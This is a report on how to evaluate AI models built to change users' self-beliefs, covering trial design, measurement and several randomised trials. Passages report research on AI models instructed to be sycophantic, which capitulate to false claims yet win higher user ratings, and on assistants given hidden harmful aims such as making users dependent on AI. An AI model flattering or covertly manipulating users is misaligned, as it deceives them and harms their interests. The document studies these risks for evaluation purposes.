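Machine learning can search many characteristics at once for differences in effect, including combinations such as low self-esteem and poor recent marks. A causal forest builds hundreds of decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the users where the estimated effects differ most. It typically uses some users to choose the splits and others to estimate the effects, so that a chance difference that led to a split does not also distort the estimates. Averaging the trees gives a predicted effect for users with any given set of characteristics.

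A Bayesian causal forest also combines many trees, but it starts from the assumption that effects vary little, as the statisticians' reanalysis of the National Study did. For each group, it gives the probabilities of benefit and harm instead of a single estimate.

Both methods can search only the characteristics that the developer measured. They can also miss a small group with a large loss, since a causal forest needs enough people in each branch and a Bayesian forest pulls estimates for unusual groups towards the average. A search that finds no harmed group, like the one in the Canadian experiments, is therefore weak evidence that nobody is harmed. When a forest predicts a loss, it is predicting the average for similar users, not the outcome for any one person.

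The developer should check the prediction on users whose data were not used to fit the forest. Holding out these users reduces statistical power. If the developer fitted the forest on half of the 1,000 pupils per arm, and it correctly singled out pupils with low self-esteem, the loss among such pupils in the other half would be only about 2.2 standard errors.

### Comparing the spread of outcomes

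Evaluators can also check for varying effects without subgroups, by comparing the spread of marks in each arm. If the lessons changed every pupil's mark by the same amount, the average would change but the spread would not. A clear difference in spread is therefore evidence that the effect varies between pupils, even if the developer never measured the characteristic responsible.

To see how sensitive this check is, suppose marks within each self-esteem group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. Given the pass rates in the example, the standard deviation across all pupils would be about 15.1 marks in the comparison condition and 16.1 with the lessons. With 1,000 pupils per arm, that difference is about two standard errors, which is weaker evidence than the direct comparison of pupils with low self-esteem.

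Lessons that helped strong pupils most would widen the spread of scores, so a wider spread does not show that the lessons made anyone worse off. The spread can also stay the same when the effect differs between pupils, as it would if one rose from 40 to 60 and another fell from 60 to 40. An easy test can narrow the spread by giving many pupils full marks. Comparing spreads is useless for a pass-or-fail outcome, because the spread then depends only on the pass rate.

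Even specialists have drawn the wrong conclusion about individual differences. Von Hippel and Schuetze mention an article that claimed people vary in their response to antidepressants. The journal retracted the article and replaced it with a reanalysis that found no clear evidence of such variation.

### What to fix before the trial

The developer should first name the groups at risk. The size of these groups then determines the size of the trial.

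For each group, the developer should also state the largest harm that would be tolerable. If the limit for pupils with low self-esteem is a five-point fall in the pass rate, the developer could call the lessons acceptable for them only if the confidence interval excluded any larger fall. With 200 such pupils per arm this is nearly impossible, because even if the trial found no difference, the interval would include falls of almost ten points. If the lessons truly had no effect on this group, the trial would need about 1,570 of these pupils per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point fall. Ordinary recruitment would take about 7,850 pupils per arm to find that many. Recruiting extra pupils with low self-esteem would reduce the total, and the developer could weight the results to estimate the average for all pupils.

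Wu and colleagues suggest limiting the fraction harmed instead. The developer would choose who receives the treatment to get the largest gain within that limit. In the example, withholding the lessons from pupils with low self-esteem would raise the overall pass rate from 65% to 68% and lower the minimum fraction harmed from 3% to zero. But the upper bound would still be 22%, so a strict limit on that bound would block even this improvement. A limit on each group's average loss is easier to test.

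The developer also needs a stopping rule that sets when to look at the results during the trial and what would end it. Wu and colleagues describe a trial of Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis, that shows the danger of stopping too soon. About 25% of patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 31% of the comparison group, so the trial stopped enrolling patients and American regulators approved the drug in 2001. Another analysis found that serious bleeding was 1.5 percentage points more common with the drug. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2011 after further evidence.

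A good average result is therefore not enough reason to stop a trial before the groups at risk are large enough to judge. Stopping for harm can require less evidence, since a false alarm usually causes only a delay. For example, halfway through the trial with 1,000 pupils per arm, the developer could stop giving the lessons to pupils with low self-esteem if their estimated loss exceeded two standard errors. This rule would catch the 15-point loss about 57% of the time. If the lessons had no effect on the group, it would wrongly stop them about 2% of the time. Each additional look at the data would raise the risk of a false alarm, so the plan should fix the number of looks as well as the threshold. The trial would also need a test early enough in the term for stopping the lessons to protect pupils.

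## Measuring whether a self-belief changed and whether the change is good

Nobody can observe a self-belief, so most trials ask people about it. The developer of the maths assistant could ask pupils, straight after a lesson on how ability grows, whether they agree that ability can grow. This is the weakest evidence available, since pupils might agree because they now believe it, because they remember the lesson, or because they can tell which answer the developer wants.

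### Answers that please the researcher

A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers because they can tell what the researcher hopes to find. A comparison group may not remove it, because pupils who took the growth lesson know which answer that lesson favours, while pupils who took a lesson on brain functions do not.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2019), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth created demand effects on purpose to see how large they could get. They ran online experiments with about 19,000 people on 11 standard economic tasks. They told some participants they expected people to do more of something than usual, such as work or invest, and told others they expected less. The gap between these groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or 0.6 when the researchers said participants would be doing them a favour.

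The researchers consider 0.13 modest, and probably larger than the demand effect in a typical study, where nobody states the hypothesis so openly. But a demand effect of that size would account for more than a third of the belief shift that a mindset programme produced among lower achievers in the National Study of Learning Mindsets.

A developer can use the same technique to put limits on a demand effect. In an invented example, pupils rate their growth mindset from 1 to 6. Before they answer, the developer tells a random half of each group that it expects more agreement than usual and the other half that it expects less:

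| Group | Mean when told to expect more agreement | Mean when told to expect less |
|---|---|---|
| Growth lessons | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Comparison | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The largest effect consistent with these figures is 4.6 − 4.0, or 0.6 points, and the smallest is 4.4 − 4.2, or 0.2. Both are above zero so, sampling error aside, demand alone would not explain the result. The method assumes that any hidden demand effect is weaker than the open one, and that people on average go along with the researcher's wishes.

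Participants who are given cues about a study's hypothesis do not always answer in line with it. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 52 studies in which researchers gave such cues. The cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but the predicted range for a similar effect ran from 0.89 towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that telling people the hypothesis did not change their responses, even in a test of a programme to change attitudes towards a group. In a review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design is normally enough and that bounds on demand effects help where doubt remains.

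A good evaluation would have someone other than the assistant ask the questions, some days after the last lesson and in different words. Users who have talked to an assistant for months may not want to disappoint it. The questions should also be about the belief that matters. Claro, Santana and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence can grow in all dimensions*, asked 248 Chilean secondary pupils separately about people's intelligence in general, their own intelligence and particular subjects. A single online session raised growth mindset on all of these measures, but one could change without the others, because a pupil can agree that people in general can improve and still think, "I am just bad at maths."

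### When users change their standards

Even honest answers can mislead if the programme changes what people mean by them. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, trace the term "response shift" to a 1979 study in which Howard and colleagues evaluated a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard's team suspected that participants had learned to notice dogmatism in themselves and were now judging themselves by a stricter standard.

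An assistant that teaches users to notice their own mistakes could look harmful because users may start to judge themselves by a stricter standard. For instance, a trial of an AI system meant to increase intellectual humility would be hard to interpret if it relied only on users' ratings of their own humility. Random assignment does not solve this problem, since only the users taught by the system would change their standard.

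Howard's team proposed a "then-test", in which people rate themselves after the programme and immediately afterwards rate how they were before it. Suppose a user rates their dogmatism as 3 out of 7 before the programme and 4 after it, but then rates their starting point as 5. The ordinary comparison shows a rise of one point, while the then-test shows a fall of one point. The estimated response shift is the difference between the two ratings of the starting point, which is two points here.

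This correction relies on memory. In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered quality-of-life questions before and after radiotherapy and then completed a then-test. Only 60 of 162 then-test answers referred to the same period as the original answer and described the patient's condition similarly.

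The then-test is especially risky for measuring growth mindset. Vanier and colleagues note that people who expect a skill to have improved may remember their earlier skill as worse than it was. A growth mindset lesson teaches people to expect improvement, so it could make then-test scores improve even if nothing else changed. *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* reports larger benefits after a then-test adjustment, but biased memory of the starting point could also produce that pattern.

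A safer check is to have users rate the same description before and after the programme, such as a short account of someone who argues with a teacher about a wrong answer. If they rate that person as more dogmatic the second time, their standard has probably changed.

### Deciding whether one person has changed

A developer worried about harm will also want to know which users' scores got worse. Scores fluctuate even when the self-belief hasn't changed, because people misread questions or answer on a bad day. The reliable change index, which the psychologist Neil Jacobson and colleagues introduced in 1984, sets how large a change must be before it is unlikely to be due to measurement error alone.

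Blampied, in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, sets out the calculation. It needs the standard deviation of the scores before treatment (SD) and the questionnaire's test–retest reliability (r), the correlation between scores when the same people answer it twice. The standard error of measurement is the typical error in one score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r).

A change involves two scores and therefore two errors, so its standard error is larger:

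S_diff = √(2 × SEM²).

If nothing had really changed, 95% of differences would fall within 1.96 × S_diff of zero. For a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, the SEM is 10 × √0.16, or 4 points, and S_diff is √32, or about 5.7. The threshold for reliable change is therefore about 11.1 points. A user whose self-worth score rises by 12 has reliably improved, one whose score falls by 12 has reliably deteriorated, and a fall of 8 is indeterminate.

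The threshold depends heavily on which reliability figure is used. *Specialized inpatient treatment of adult anorexia nervosa* used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a questionnaire's items agree on one occasion and so doesn't capture day-to-day fluctuation. If the example questionnaire had an alpha of 0.95, using that figure would lower the threshold to 6.2 points, and many more users would appear to have changed.

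A user can be classified as "deteriorated" even if the assistant did not harm them. If each group had 1,000 users and nobody really changed, measurement error alone would put about 25 people per group in that category. Other users get worse for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The developer therefore has to compare the two groups' deterioration rates, and even then learns only the net difference.

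The index also misses many real changes. McAleavey (2021) argues in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index* that researchers often miscalculate it and that simple alternatives usually lead to fewer wrong conclusions, largely because the index is insensitive to real change. In the example, a user whose true score fell by 5 points, half a standard deviation, would count as deteriorated only about 14% of the time. The developer could detect smaller changes by averaging four scores before the lessons and four after, which would lower the threshold to about 5.5 points if the errors were independent.

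### What users do and what others record

Behaviour, such as attempting difficult problems, is the next step between message and outcome. In the Chilean trial, Claro and colleagues found that the session increased both pupils' mindset scores and their tendency to seek challenges. A developer could copy the national study's worksheet task, in which pupils chose between easy and hard problems.

Such a choice is better evidence than agreement with a statement, though a pupil risks little by choosing hard problems for a worksheet that nobody will mark. Demand effects may also be weaker for behaviour that takes effort. In experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, simply stating the hypothesis had almost no effect on how hard people worked at an unpaid task.

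An assistant can spoil the measure by recommending the harder problems itself, because more pupils would then attempt them even if no pupil's belief had changed. The developer should therefore record a choice that pupils make elsewhere, such as which homework sheet they take from the teacher. The results of those choices also matter, since a pupil who keeps choosing problems far beyond their ability and abandoning them has not benefited.

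A wish to please is less likely to distort grades and attendance than survey answers, because other people record them. These records also cover pupils who stop using the assistant or ignore surveys. Totonchi and colleagues, by contrast, had to exclude students who answered neither of their later surveys. If the pupils a system discourages are the ones who stop answering, a survey will make the system look safer than it is.

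These records have their own weaknesses. A teacher who knows which pupils have the assistant may mark them more generously. Homework marks may reflect the assistant's work, so the grade should come from a test that pupils take without it. Attendance is more objective, but pupils miss school for many reasons unrelated to their beliefs about themselves, and a change in those beliefs might not affect attendance.

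### Taking the assistant away

Once a mindset programme is over, any benefit must come from what pupils learned. Users may still have access to an assistant when the developer measures its effect, so they can do better with its help without having learned anything.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities in a study of news rather than self-beliefs. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 adults judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. They first judged four items alone, then discussed them with an AI chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

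Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot's help, but there was no sign that people learned to judge better on their own. When they judged new items alone after the chat, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more of the fake items. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any chat, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could easily be due to chance.

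It is less certain that the chatbot made people worse. No group practised without it, so boredom or harder items could also have lowered accuracy. Rani and colleagues mention mental fatigue as a possible reason for the drop after each chat. Some of the 105 people they recruited dropped out, and these people may have differed from those who stayed.

They contrast their result with earlier work by Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI system durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The findings are compatible, because a person can keep a corrected belief without becoming better at judging the next claim. Similarly, a pupil might remain convinced that ability grows but still need the assistant to identify which parts of maths to work on.

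To test whether the benefit lasts or pupils come to depend on the assistant, a developer can withdraw it from a random half of them midway through the year. Some weeks later, every pupil, including those in the comparison group, takes the same test without help. If pupils who lost the assistant do as well as those who kept it, and both do better than the comparison group, the benefit lasted. If those who lost it do worse than the comparison group, they had probably come to depend on it.

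### A more positive belief and a more accurate one

A lasting change in belief can be for the worse. Most questionnaires in mindset trials treat a higher score as an improvement, but a pupil who becomes more confident may also become less well calibrated, meaning that their belief about their ability is further from their measured performance.

The simplest way to measure a self-belief is to ask for a prediction. Suppose a pupil expects 50% on the next test and gets 65%. After a term with the assistant, the same pupil expects 80% and gets 66%. Confidence has risen by 30 points and performance by one, and the prediction has gone from 15 points too low to 14 too high. If half the class guesses 15 points too low and the other half 15 too high, the average error is zero, so the developer should also report the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction.

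A pupil can predict their total mark correctly with little idea of which questions they can answer. Suppose a pupil gets all five fractions questions on a test right, but only one of the five equations questions. If they had given every question a 60% chance of being right, they would have predicted their total of six exactly without knowing what to revise. They would have predicted the same total by giving each fractions question 100% and each equations question 20%, but then they would also have known to revise equations.

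The Brier score captures this difference. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The first pupil scores 0.24 and the second 0.08. An assistant that gave an accurate account of a pupil's strengths should improve this score even if the pupil's overall confidence stayed the same.

Pupils who are badly miscalibrated at first will tend to look better calibrated the second time, because an extreme first guess is partly due to chance. Evaluators therefore need a comparison group for calibration as much as for grades.

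Some self-beliefs, such as the belief that one is worthy of love, can't be checked against performance. The belief that ability can grow is too vague to score, but a developer can turn it into a prediction by asking pupils how many marks they would gain from 20 minutes of practice a day. If pupils who then do the practice gain about four marks, an assistant that led them to expect 20 marks has made them more optimistic but less accurate.

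Accuracy and wellbeing often improve together, as when a capable pupil who expects to fail learns that they are doing well. They can also conflict:

- A pupil who is sure they understand equations learns a week before the exam that they do not. They feel worse that evening, but they still have time to revise.
- A pupil with the same false confidence hears the truth after their last ever maths exam. It hurts just as much and is far less useful.
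- A student with weak science grades becomes convinced that they will get into medical school. They are happier for months, and then find that they applied nowhere else.

A fall in confidence is therefore not always harmful. In the trial by Totonchi and colleagues, the students whose expectations fell might have been better off if they had been overconfident, but if their expectations had been accurate, the writing activities left them too pessimistic. A developer can tell which happened only by comparing each student's expected grade with the one they got.

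The developer should therefore measure accuracy and wellbeing separately, and decide before the trial how much loss of one would be acceptable for a gain in the other. Combining them into a single score would hide the conflict. The timing of the wellbeing survey also matters, because a survey on the evening of bad news would miss the benefit of a better exam result later.

### Approval from users

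Developers can easily measure how users feel about an assistant by asking for a rating after each conversation. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain show why these ratings are a poor guide to whether an assistant does its users good. They set up one language model in four ways. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. Two others were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, meaning to flatter users and agree with them. The baseline version had no special instructions.

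The researchers first challenged each version on factual questions by repeatedly arguing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the baseline 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Then 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic version 4.47. For satisfaction, the objective version averaged 3.76 and the baseline 4.41.

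People changed their opinions about equally often with each version. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline, though the overall evidence for a difference between versions was borderline. The policy questions had no agreed answer, so lower confidence could have been either a loss or healthy doubt. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

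Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their experiments do not show that people prefer wrong answers. They also could not separate disagreement from tone. Users may have disliked how the objective version expressed its criticism, and a warmer version might have been just as accurate and more popular.

Even so, a developer who chose between assistants by their ratings would have rejected the one that best resisted false claims. The risk is greater when the assistant talks about users themselves, since a pupil may mind being told that they are weak at equations more than being contradicted about the working week. Developers should not use ratings to decide which version is better for users. Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people will keep using a system, which matters because an assistant cannot help people who have stopped using it.

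### Automated raters

Reading thousands of conversations takes a long time, so many researchers have a language model rate them. The model can check whether an assistant promised too much or insulted a user, but its ratings don't measure how much a conversation changed the user.

For their PUPPET dataset, described in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 adults in the United States and Britain ask an AI assistant for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing. Some assistants had a hidden aim, which could be benign or harmful (such as making the user dependent on AI). Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support".

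The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which produced nine scores for each conversation. Eight were essentially unrelated to how much the participant's belief had changed, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. A developer therefore could not rely on these scores to tell whether an assistant had changed users' beliefs. The methods are still useful for detecting manipulative wording, which can be wrong even when it persuades nobody.

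Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the change directly from the conversation and the participant's first rating. Across the four models, predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, so the best model's predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation between people. Their typical error was 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone. Adding participants' demographic details and personality scores made little difference.

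The models were least accurate when the assistant used personal information for a benign aim, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34. This condition is most like a well-meant system for changing self-beliefs. However, the beliefs in PUPPET were mostly about the world, and participants rated them right after the conversation, so the models might predict lasting changes in how people see themselves more or less accurately.

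### Simulated users

A developer could even replace the people in a trial with language models that play them. The models would receive the profiles of real pupils, talk to the assistant and answer the questionnaire, at a small fraction of the cost. Researchers often defend such simulations by showing that the models' answers look like those of real people.

Li and Ji (2026) show in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* that this defence fails. A simulation can reproduce people's answers roughly and still badly misestimate the difference between the groups. Suppose real pupils average 60 points on a confidence scale without the lessons and 62 with them, while simulated pupils average 60 and 70. If individual pupils' scores differ by tens of points, the simulated scores will look realistic in both groups, but the estimated effect will be five times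 the real one.

Li and Ji used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none. Three language models simulated each participant's answers. They predicted individual answers almost as accurately as simple statistical models fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the correlation between errors in individual answers and errors in estimated effects was only 0.10. Adding examples of similar people's real answers to the prompt made the simulated answers more realistic but usually made the estimated effects less accurate.

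One of the errors was to overstate how closely people's beliefs are related to their actions. Among the real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action. Among participants simulated by one of the models, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt included an instruction to reason from a theory linking values to behaviour. This error is particularly relevant to self-beliefs because mindset programmes have often changed beliefs without changing results, and testing on simulated pupils who act on their beliefs too readily would miss that failure.

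The three models were small and are no longer recent, and climate messages differ from lessons about oneself. A newer model might do better, but its developer would have to show that by using it to predict the effects measured in real trials. Those trials should be unpublished, since a model may have been trained on the results of famous ones such as the national study.

Li and Ji think simulated effects can help researchers choose which designs to test on people. Simulated users also help developers find dangerous replies before a trial, because this requires knowing only what the assistant says, not how a person would react. If an assistant tells a simulated pupil who mentions self-harm to try harder, it has still produced that reply, even if the pupil is unrealistic. The developer can simulate pupils who are desperate, boastful or dyslexic, or who have failed the same exam three times,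 and fix any dangerous replies without exposing anyone to them.

Finding no dangerous replies is weaker evidence. If 3,000 simulated conversations contain none, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 100,000 users who each had one conversation would receive about 100 dangerous replies. This upper limit applies only to conversations like the simulated ones, and real pupils will type things nobody thought to simulate.

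An automated rater can flag dangerous replies during the trial, but people must check each flag. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous reply, and the rater catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct. The staff would have to read 1,089 conversations instead of 100,000. They should also read a random sample of the others, because the rater would have missed ten dangerous replies.

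## Randomised trials of AI systems designed to change self-beliefs

Tests with simulated pupils can reveal dangerous replies, but only a trial with real people can show whether a system helps them. Few such trials exist, and some early work focused on safety instead. Levonian and colleagues (2024) wrote a conversation about growth mindset for Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor used mainly by low-income pupils in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. Educators tried to provoke bad replies before pupils tested it. Researchers have since run randomised trials of several systems designed to change how people see themselves, although some of these trials didn't measure the self-belief that the system targeted.

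### A growth mindset lesson in Bangalore

The closest AI counterpart to the school mindset programmes is a chatbot that Harvard researchers tested at a private English-medium school in Bangalore. *Using Conversational AI to Teach Growth Mindset Skills to Youths in India*, the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a 45-minute lesson for grades 6 to 8, spread over two class periods. The chatbot covers what a growth mindset is, how the brain changes with learning, and how the idea applies in role-playing scenarios. In each part it asks pupils questions, such as how they would define a growth mindset in their own words. A copy of the entry at Syfrah (2026) adds that the lesson follows a script with comics and pauses for brief discussion. Pupils therefore see mostly the same material, which makes the lesson easier to evaluate than an open conversation.

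The trial enrolled 383 pupils. Half took the lesson, and the other half did their usual classwork and received a 15-minute version after seven weeks. Parents could opt their children out. Pupils answered questionnaires at the start and after three and seven weeks. The main outcomes are a six-item scale of anxiety and depression and pupils' ratings of the lesson. Growth mindset beliefs are a secondary outcome. The trial finished on 9 January 2026, but no results appear to be public.

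When results appear, a benefit will be hard to attribute to the growth message, because pupils may have enjoyed the novelty of a chatbot or the break from classwork. An earlier trial in Indian schools, which used no AI, had a stricter design. In ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computerized Single Session Interventions for Indian Adolescents*, 958 pupils took either one of three programmes, including one on growth mindset, or a lesson on study skills. That trial was triple-blind, whereas everyone in the Bangalore trial could tell who had the chatbot.

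The Bangalore trial is also small for its purpose. With 383 pupils, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.29 standard deviations, without adjusting for pupils' initial symptoms. The researchers planned to analyse pupils with elevated symptoms separately. If these were a third of the sample, the smallest effect the trial could detect as reliably among them would be about 0.5 standard deviations. A smaller benefit is quite possible, since the Healthy Minds module had no significant effect on American teenagers' depression after six months.

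The researchers submitted the registration a month after the first pupil enrolled, so it protects less against hindsight than one filed beforehand. None of the listed outcomes is a count of pupils who got worse. Other researchers will not be able to count them either, because the team does not intend to share individual data, citing the school's privacy concerns.

### Twelve minutes on intellectual humility

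Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision. Psychologists often treat it as a stable trait, and neither a five-week philosophy course nor a week-long philosophy camp measurably raised it. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tested whether a conversation with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, could raise it.

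The conversation had three stages of about four minutes each:

1. Participants recalled the main ideas of intellectual humility and explained them in their own words.
2. They applied these ideas to scenarios and analysed their own responses, for example by separating facts from opinions.
3. They invented scenarios, or gave examples of their own, in which humility helped or its absence caused trouble, and explained why.

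Mahjabin and Baten instructed the model to be friendly and accepting, to keep each reply to about 20 to 40 words, and to end with exactly one open question that built on the participant's last answer. A timer controlled when participants could move to the next stage, so the model could not rush or skip a stage.

The 400 participants were American adults recruited online. Half had this conversation, and the others talked with the same model for a similar time about healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. This comparison rules out merely chatting with an AI system as the cause of the higher scores, but it cannot show whether the questions mattered, because a page of text about humility might have worked as well.

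Participants rated six statements about themselves from 1 to 7 before the conversation, immediately after it and 14 days later. The average rating rose by 0.26 points after the humility conversation and 0.07 after the others. The difference of 0.19 is roughly equivalent to each person raising one of their six answers by one point.

Mahjabin and Baten report an effect size of 0.46, which they call moderate. This figure matches the difference divided by the standard deviation of the changes in people's scores. That standard deviation is small because people's scores changed little. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores themselves (0.76) gives about 0.25. The second figure is better for comparing the result with the effects of mindset programmes on grades.

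After 14 days, the difference between the groups was again 0.19, based on complete data from 346 people and usable partial data from others. Both groups' scores had fallen by about 0.12 since the conversation, so the treated group kept its advantage but lost part of its gain. The estimate is also imprecise enough that the advantage could have shrunk by almost half between the two measurements without the trial detecting it.

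### Who changed, and who might have been harmed

By the reliable change index, 14.5% of the people who had the humility conversation improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 4.5% of the others. Two people (1.0%) who had the conversation reliably declined, as did five (2.5%) of the others. Roughly a third of participants probably started so near the top of the scale that they could not have shown a reliable improvement.

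The low rate of decline is limited evidence of safety because it counts only people who became less humble. The people most at risk may be those who already doubt their own judgement too much. If the conversation made them doubt it further, their questionnaire scores would improve. One of the questionnaire's six statements is "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", and a person with crippling self-doubt would agree strongly. To detect this harm, the researchers would have had to measure something like self-esteem, anxiety or willingness to make decisions.

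The effect seems to have differed between people. Changes in score had a standard deviation of 0.45 in the treated group and 0.34 in the comparison group, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Very different patterns could explain this gap. If 29% of people gained about 0.65 points and the rest gained nothing, that would match both the average effect and the extra spread, and nobody would have become less humble because of the treatment. But if individual effects followed a bell curve and were unrelated to ordinary fluctuations in score, about a quarter of people would have ended up at least slightly less humble than they would have been otherwise.

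Mahjabin and Baten tested whether political affiliation or any of five broad personality traits moderated the effect, and found no statistically significant moderators. They conclude that the effect generalises across these groups, but the trial was too small to show this. If the effects in two equally large groups had differed by half the average effect, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting the difference. The estimated effect was 0.16 points for Democrats and 0.07 points higher for Republicans, but the confidence interval for the gap ran from −0.14 to 0.27. The conversation could therefore have had almost no effect on Republicans, or a much larger effect on them than on Democrats.

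The analysis adjusts for participants' initial humility but does not report whether the effect varied with it. Initial humility is the most obvious moderator to test, since people who start with little have the most to learn and may also be the least willing to take the lesson seriously.

### Rating oneself on a trait just taught

The model was instructed to teach participants the limits of their knowledge, openness to opposing views and willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence is strong. The questionnaire closely follows these lessons, with items on whether participants question their own opinions, value different ones and reconsider when they see new evidence. Participants who had just spent 12 minutes on why these habits are admirable would know which answers were desirable, but those who had been defending cats would not.

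A demand effect could be large enough to matter. In the pooled analysis of 52 studies, cues about the hypothesis moved answers by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, nearly as much as the 0.25 in this trial. The difference lasted two weeks, which is some evidence that participants weren't only trying to please the researchers. But they could have remembered the lesson, and they were answering the same six questions for the third time. A response shift towards stricter standards could bias the scores in the opposite direction.

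Mahjabin and Baten defend their use of self-reports. They argue that a behavioural test of humility could easily measure something else, since a person may be polite in an argument to avoid conflict, or look up information out of anxiety. They add that the questionnaire asks people about their habits rather than how humble they are, and that scores on such questionnaires correlate with behaviour like seeking information and acknowledging the limits of one's knowledge.

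These are good reasons to use the questionnaire to compare people who have not had the lesson, but much weaker reasons to trust it just after the lesson, which could change how people answer without changing the behaviour that usually goes with those answers. A behavioural test would be useful even if it didn't capture all of humility. Participants could answer factual questions, say how sure they are, and then see either good or bad evidence against their answers. If the conversation had worked, their confidence would match their accuracy more closely, and they would change their minds more often for good evidence but not for bad. Someone who had only become less sure of everything would fail this test.

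The trial therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in its title. A short conversation with an AI system changed how people described their own humility, and the change lasted at least two weeks. It is unknown whether they became more willing to admit mistakes, and Mahjabin and Baten acknowledge that they did not establish effects on reasoning or behaviour.

### An exercise coach that changed beliefs more than activity

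A trial of an exercise app measured behaviour as well as beliefs. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes an iPhone app built around Beebo, a chatbot that draws on an established coaching programme. Beebo first asks users about their reasons for exercising, their circumstances and what gets in their way. It then helps them make a weekly plan, which they can ask it to change, for example to swap a walk for a bike ride. It sends encouraging messages and checks in regularly, and a garden on the phone's lock screen grows as users complete their plans.

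For four weeks, 26 people used this app and 28 used a version without a language model. The comparison version kept the garden, weekly plans and reminders, and asked the same reflective questions, but did not use the answers. The comparison is demanding because this version was already a reasonable product.

The largest differences were in mindset. Users' belief that their current activity is good for their health rose by 1.2 points out of 5 with Beebo and 0.8 without. In daily surveys, users' view of themselves as physically active people also rose, by an estimated 0.8 points with Beebo and 0.3 without. Self-efficacy for exercise did not change in either group. Jörke and colleagues did not test the survey differences for statistical significance, because they had measured many outcomes without firm predictions.

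Participants' watches recorded a substantial rise in activity in both groups, of about 1,680 steps a day overall. The rise was an estimated 692 steps smaller with Beebo (95% confidence interval from about 1,540 fewer to 155 more). Activity seemed to hold up better over the four weeks with Beebo, but both differences were within the range of chance. The share of people who did the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose more with Beebo (from 31% to 74%) than without it (from 41% to 71%). With so few participants, a developer could make either version look better by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

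Jörke and colleagues suggest that the change in mindset may come before a longer-term change in behaviour, but they did not follow the participants after the four weeks. Beebo may also have made people content with what they were already doing. One user realised that digging in the garden counted as exercise, but another complained that the chatbot "kind of was talking me out of doing the work". Believing that one's current activity is healthy helps only if the belief is accurate. Researchers could use the watch data to check whether this belief rose mainly in people who had become more active.

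Before the trial, the researchers had four experts try to provoke unsafe replies, and they tested their safety filters on 600 examples. These precautions reduce the risk of dangerous advice, but they would not show whether friendly advice with nothing dangerous in it had discouraged a user from exercising.

### Rewriting painful thoughts about oneself

An older line of work uses cognitive restructuring, a standard therapy technique in which people look for errors in a distressing thought and write a more balanced one. In *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*, Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023) put a tool for this on the website of Mental Health America, a charity. The tool used GPT-3, a language model that is now several generations old.

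The tool takes users through five steps. The user writes down a thought, such as "I'll never complete my PhD", describes what prompted it, such as a failed project, and then names the emotion and rates its strength. The model suggests which "thinking traps" the thought may contain, such as catastrophising (assuming the worst). Finally, it offers three ways to reframe the thought. The user can edit or replace these, or ask the model to make them more practical or supportive. For example, it might suggest that the failed project taught the student something useful for the next one.

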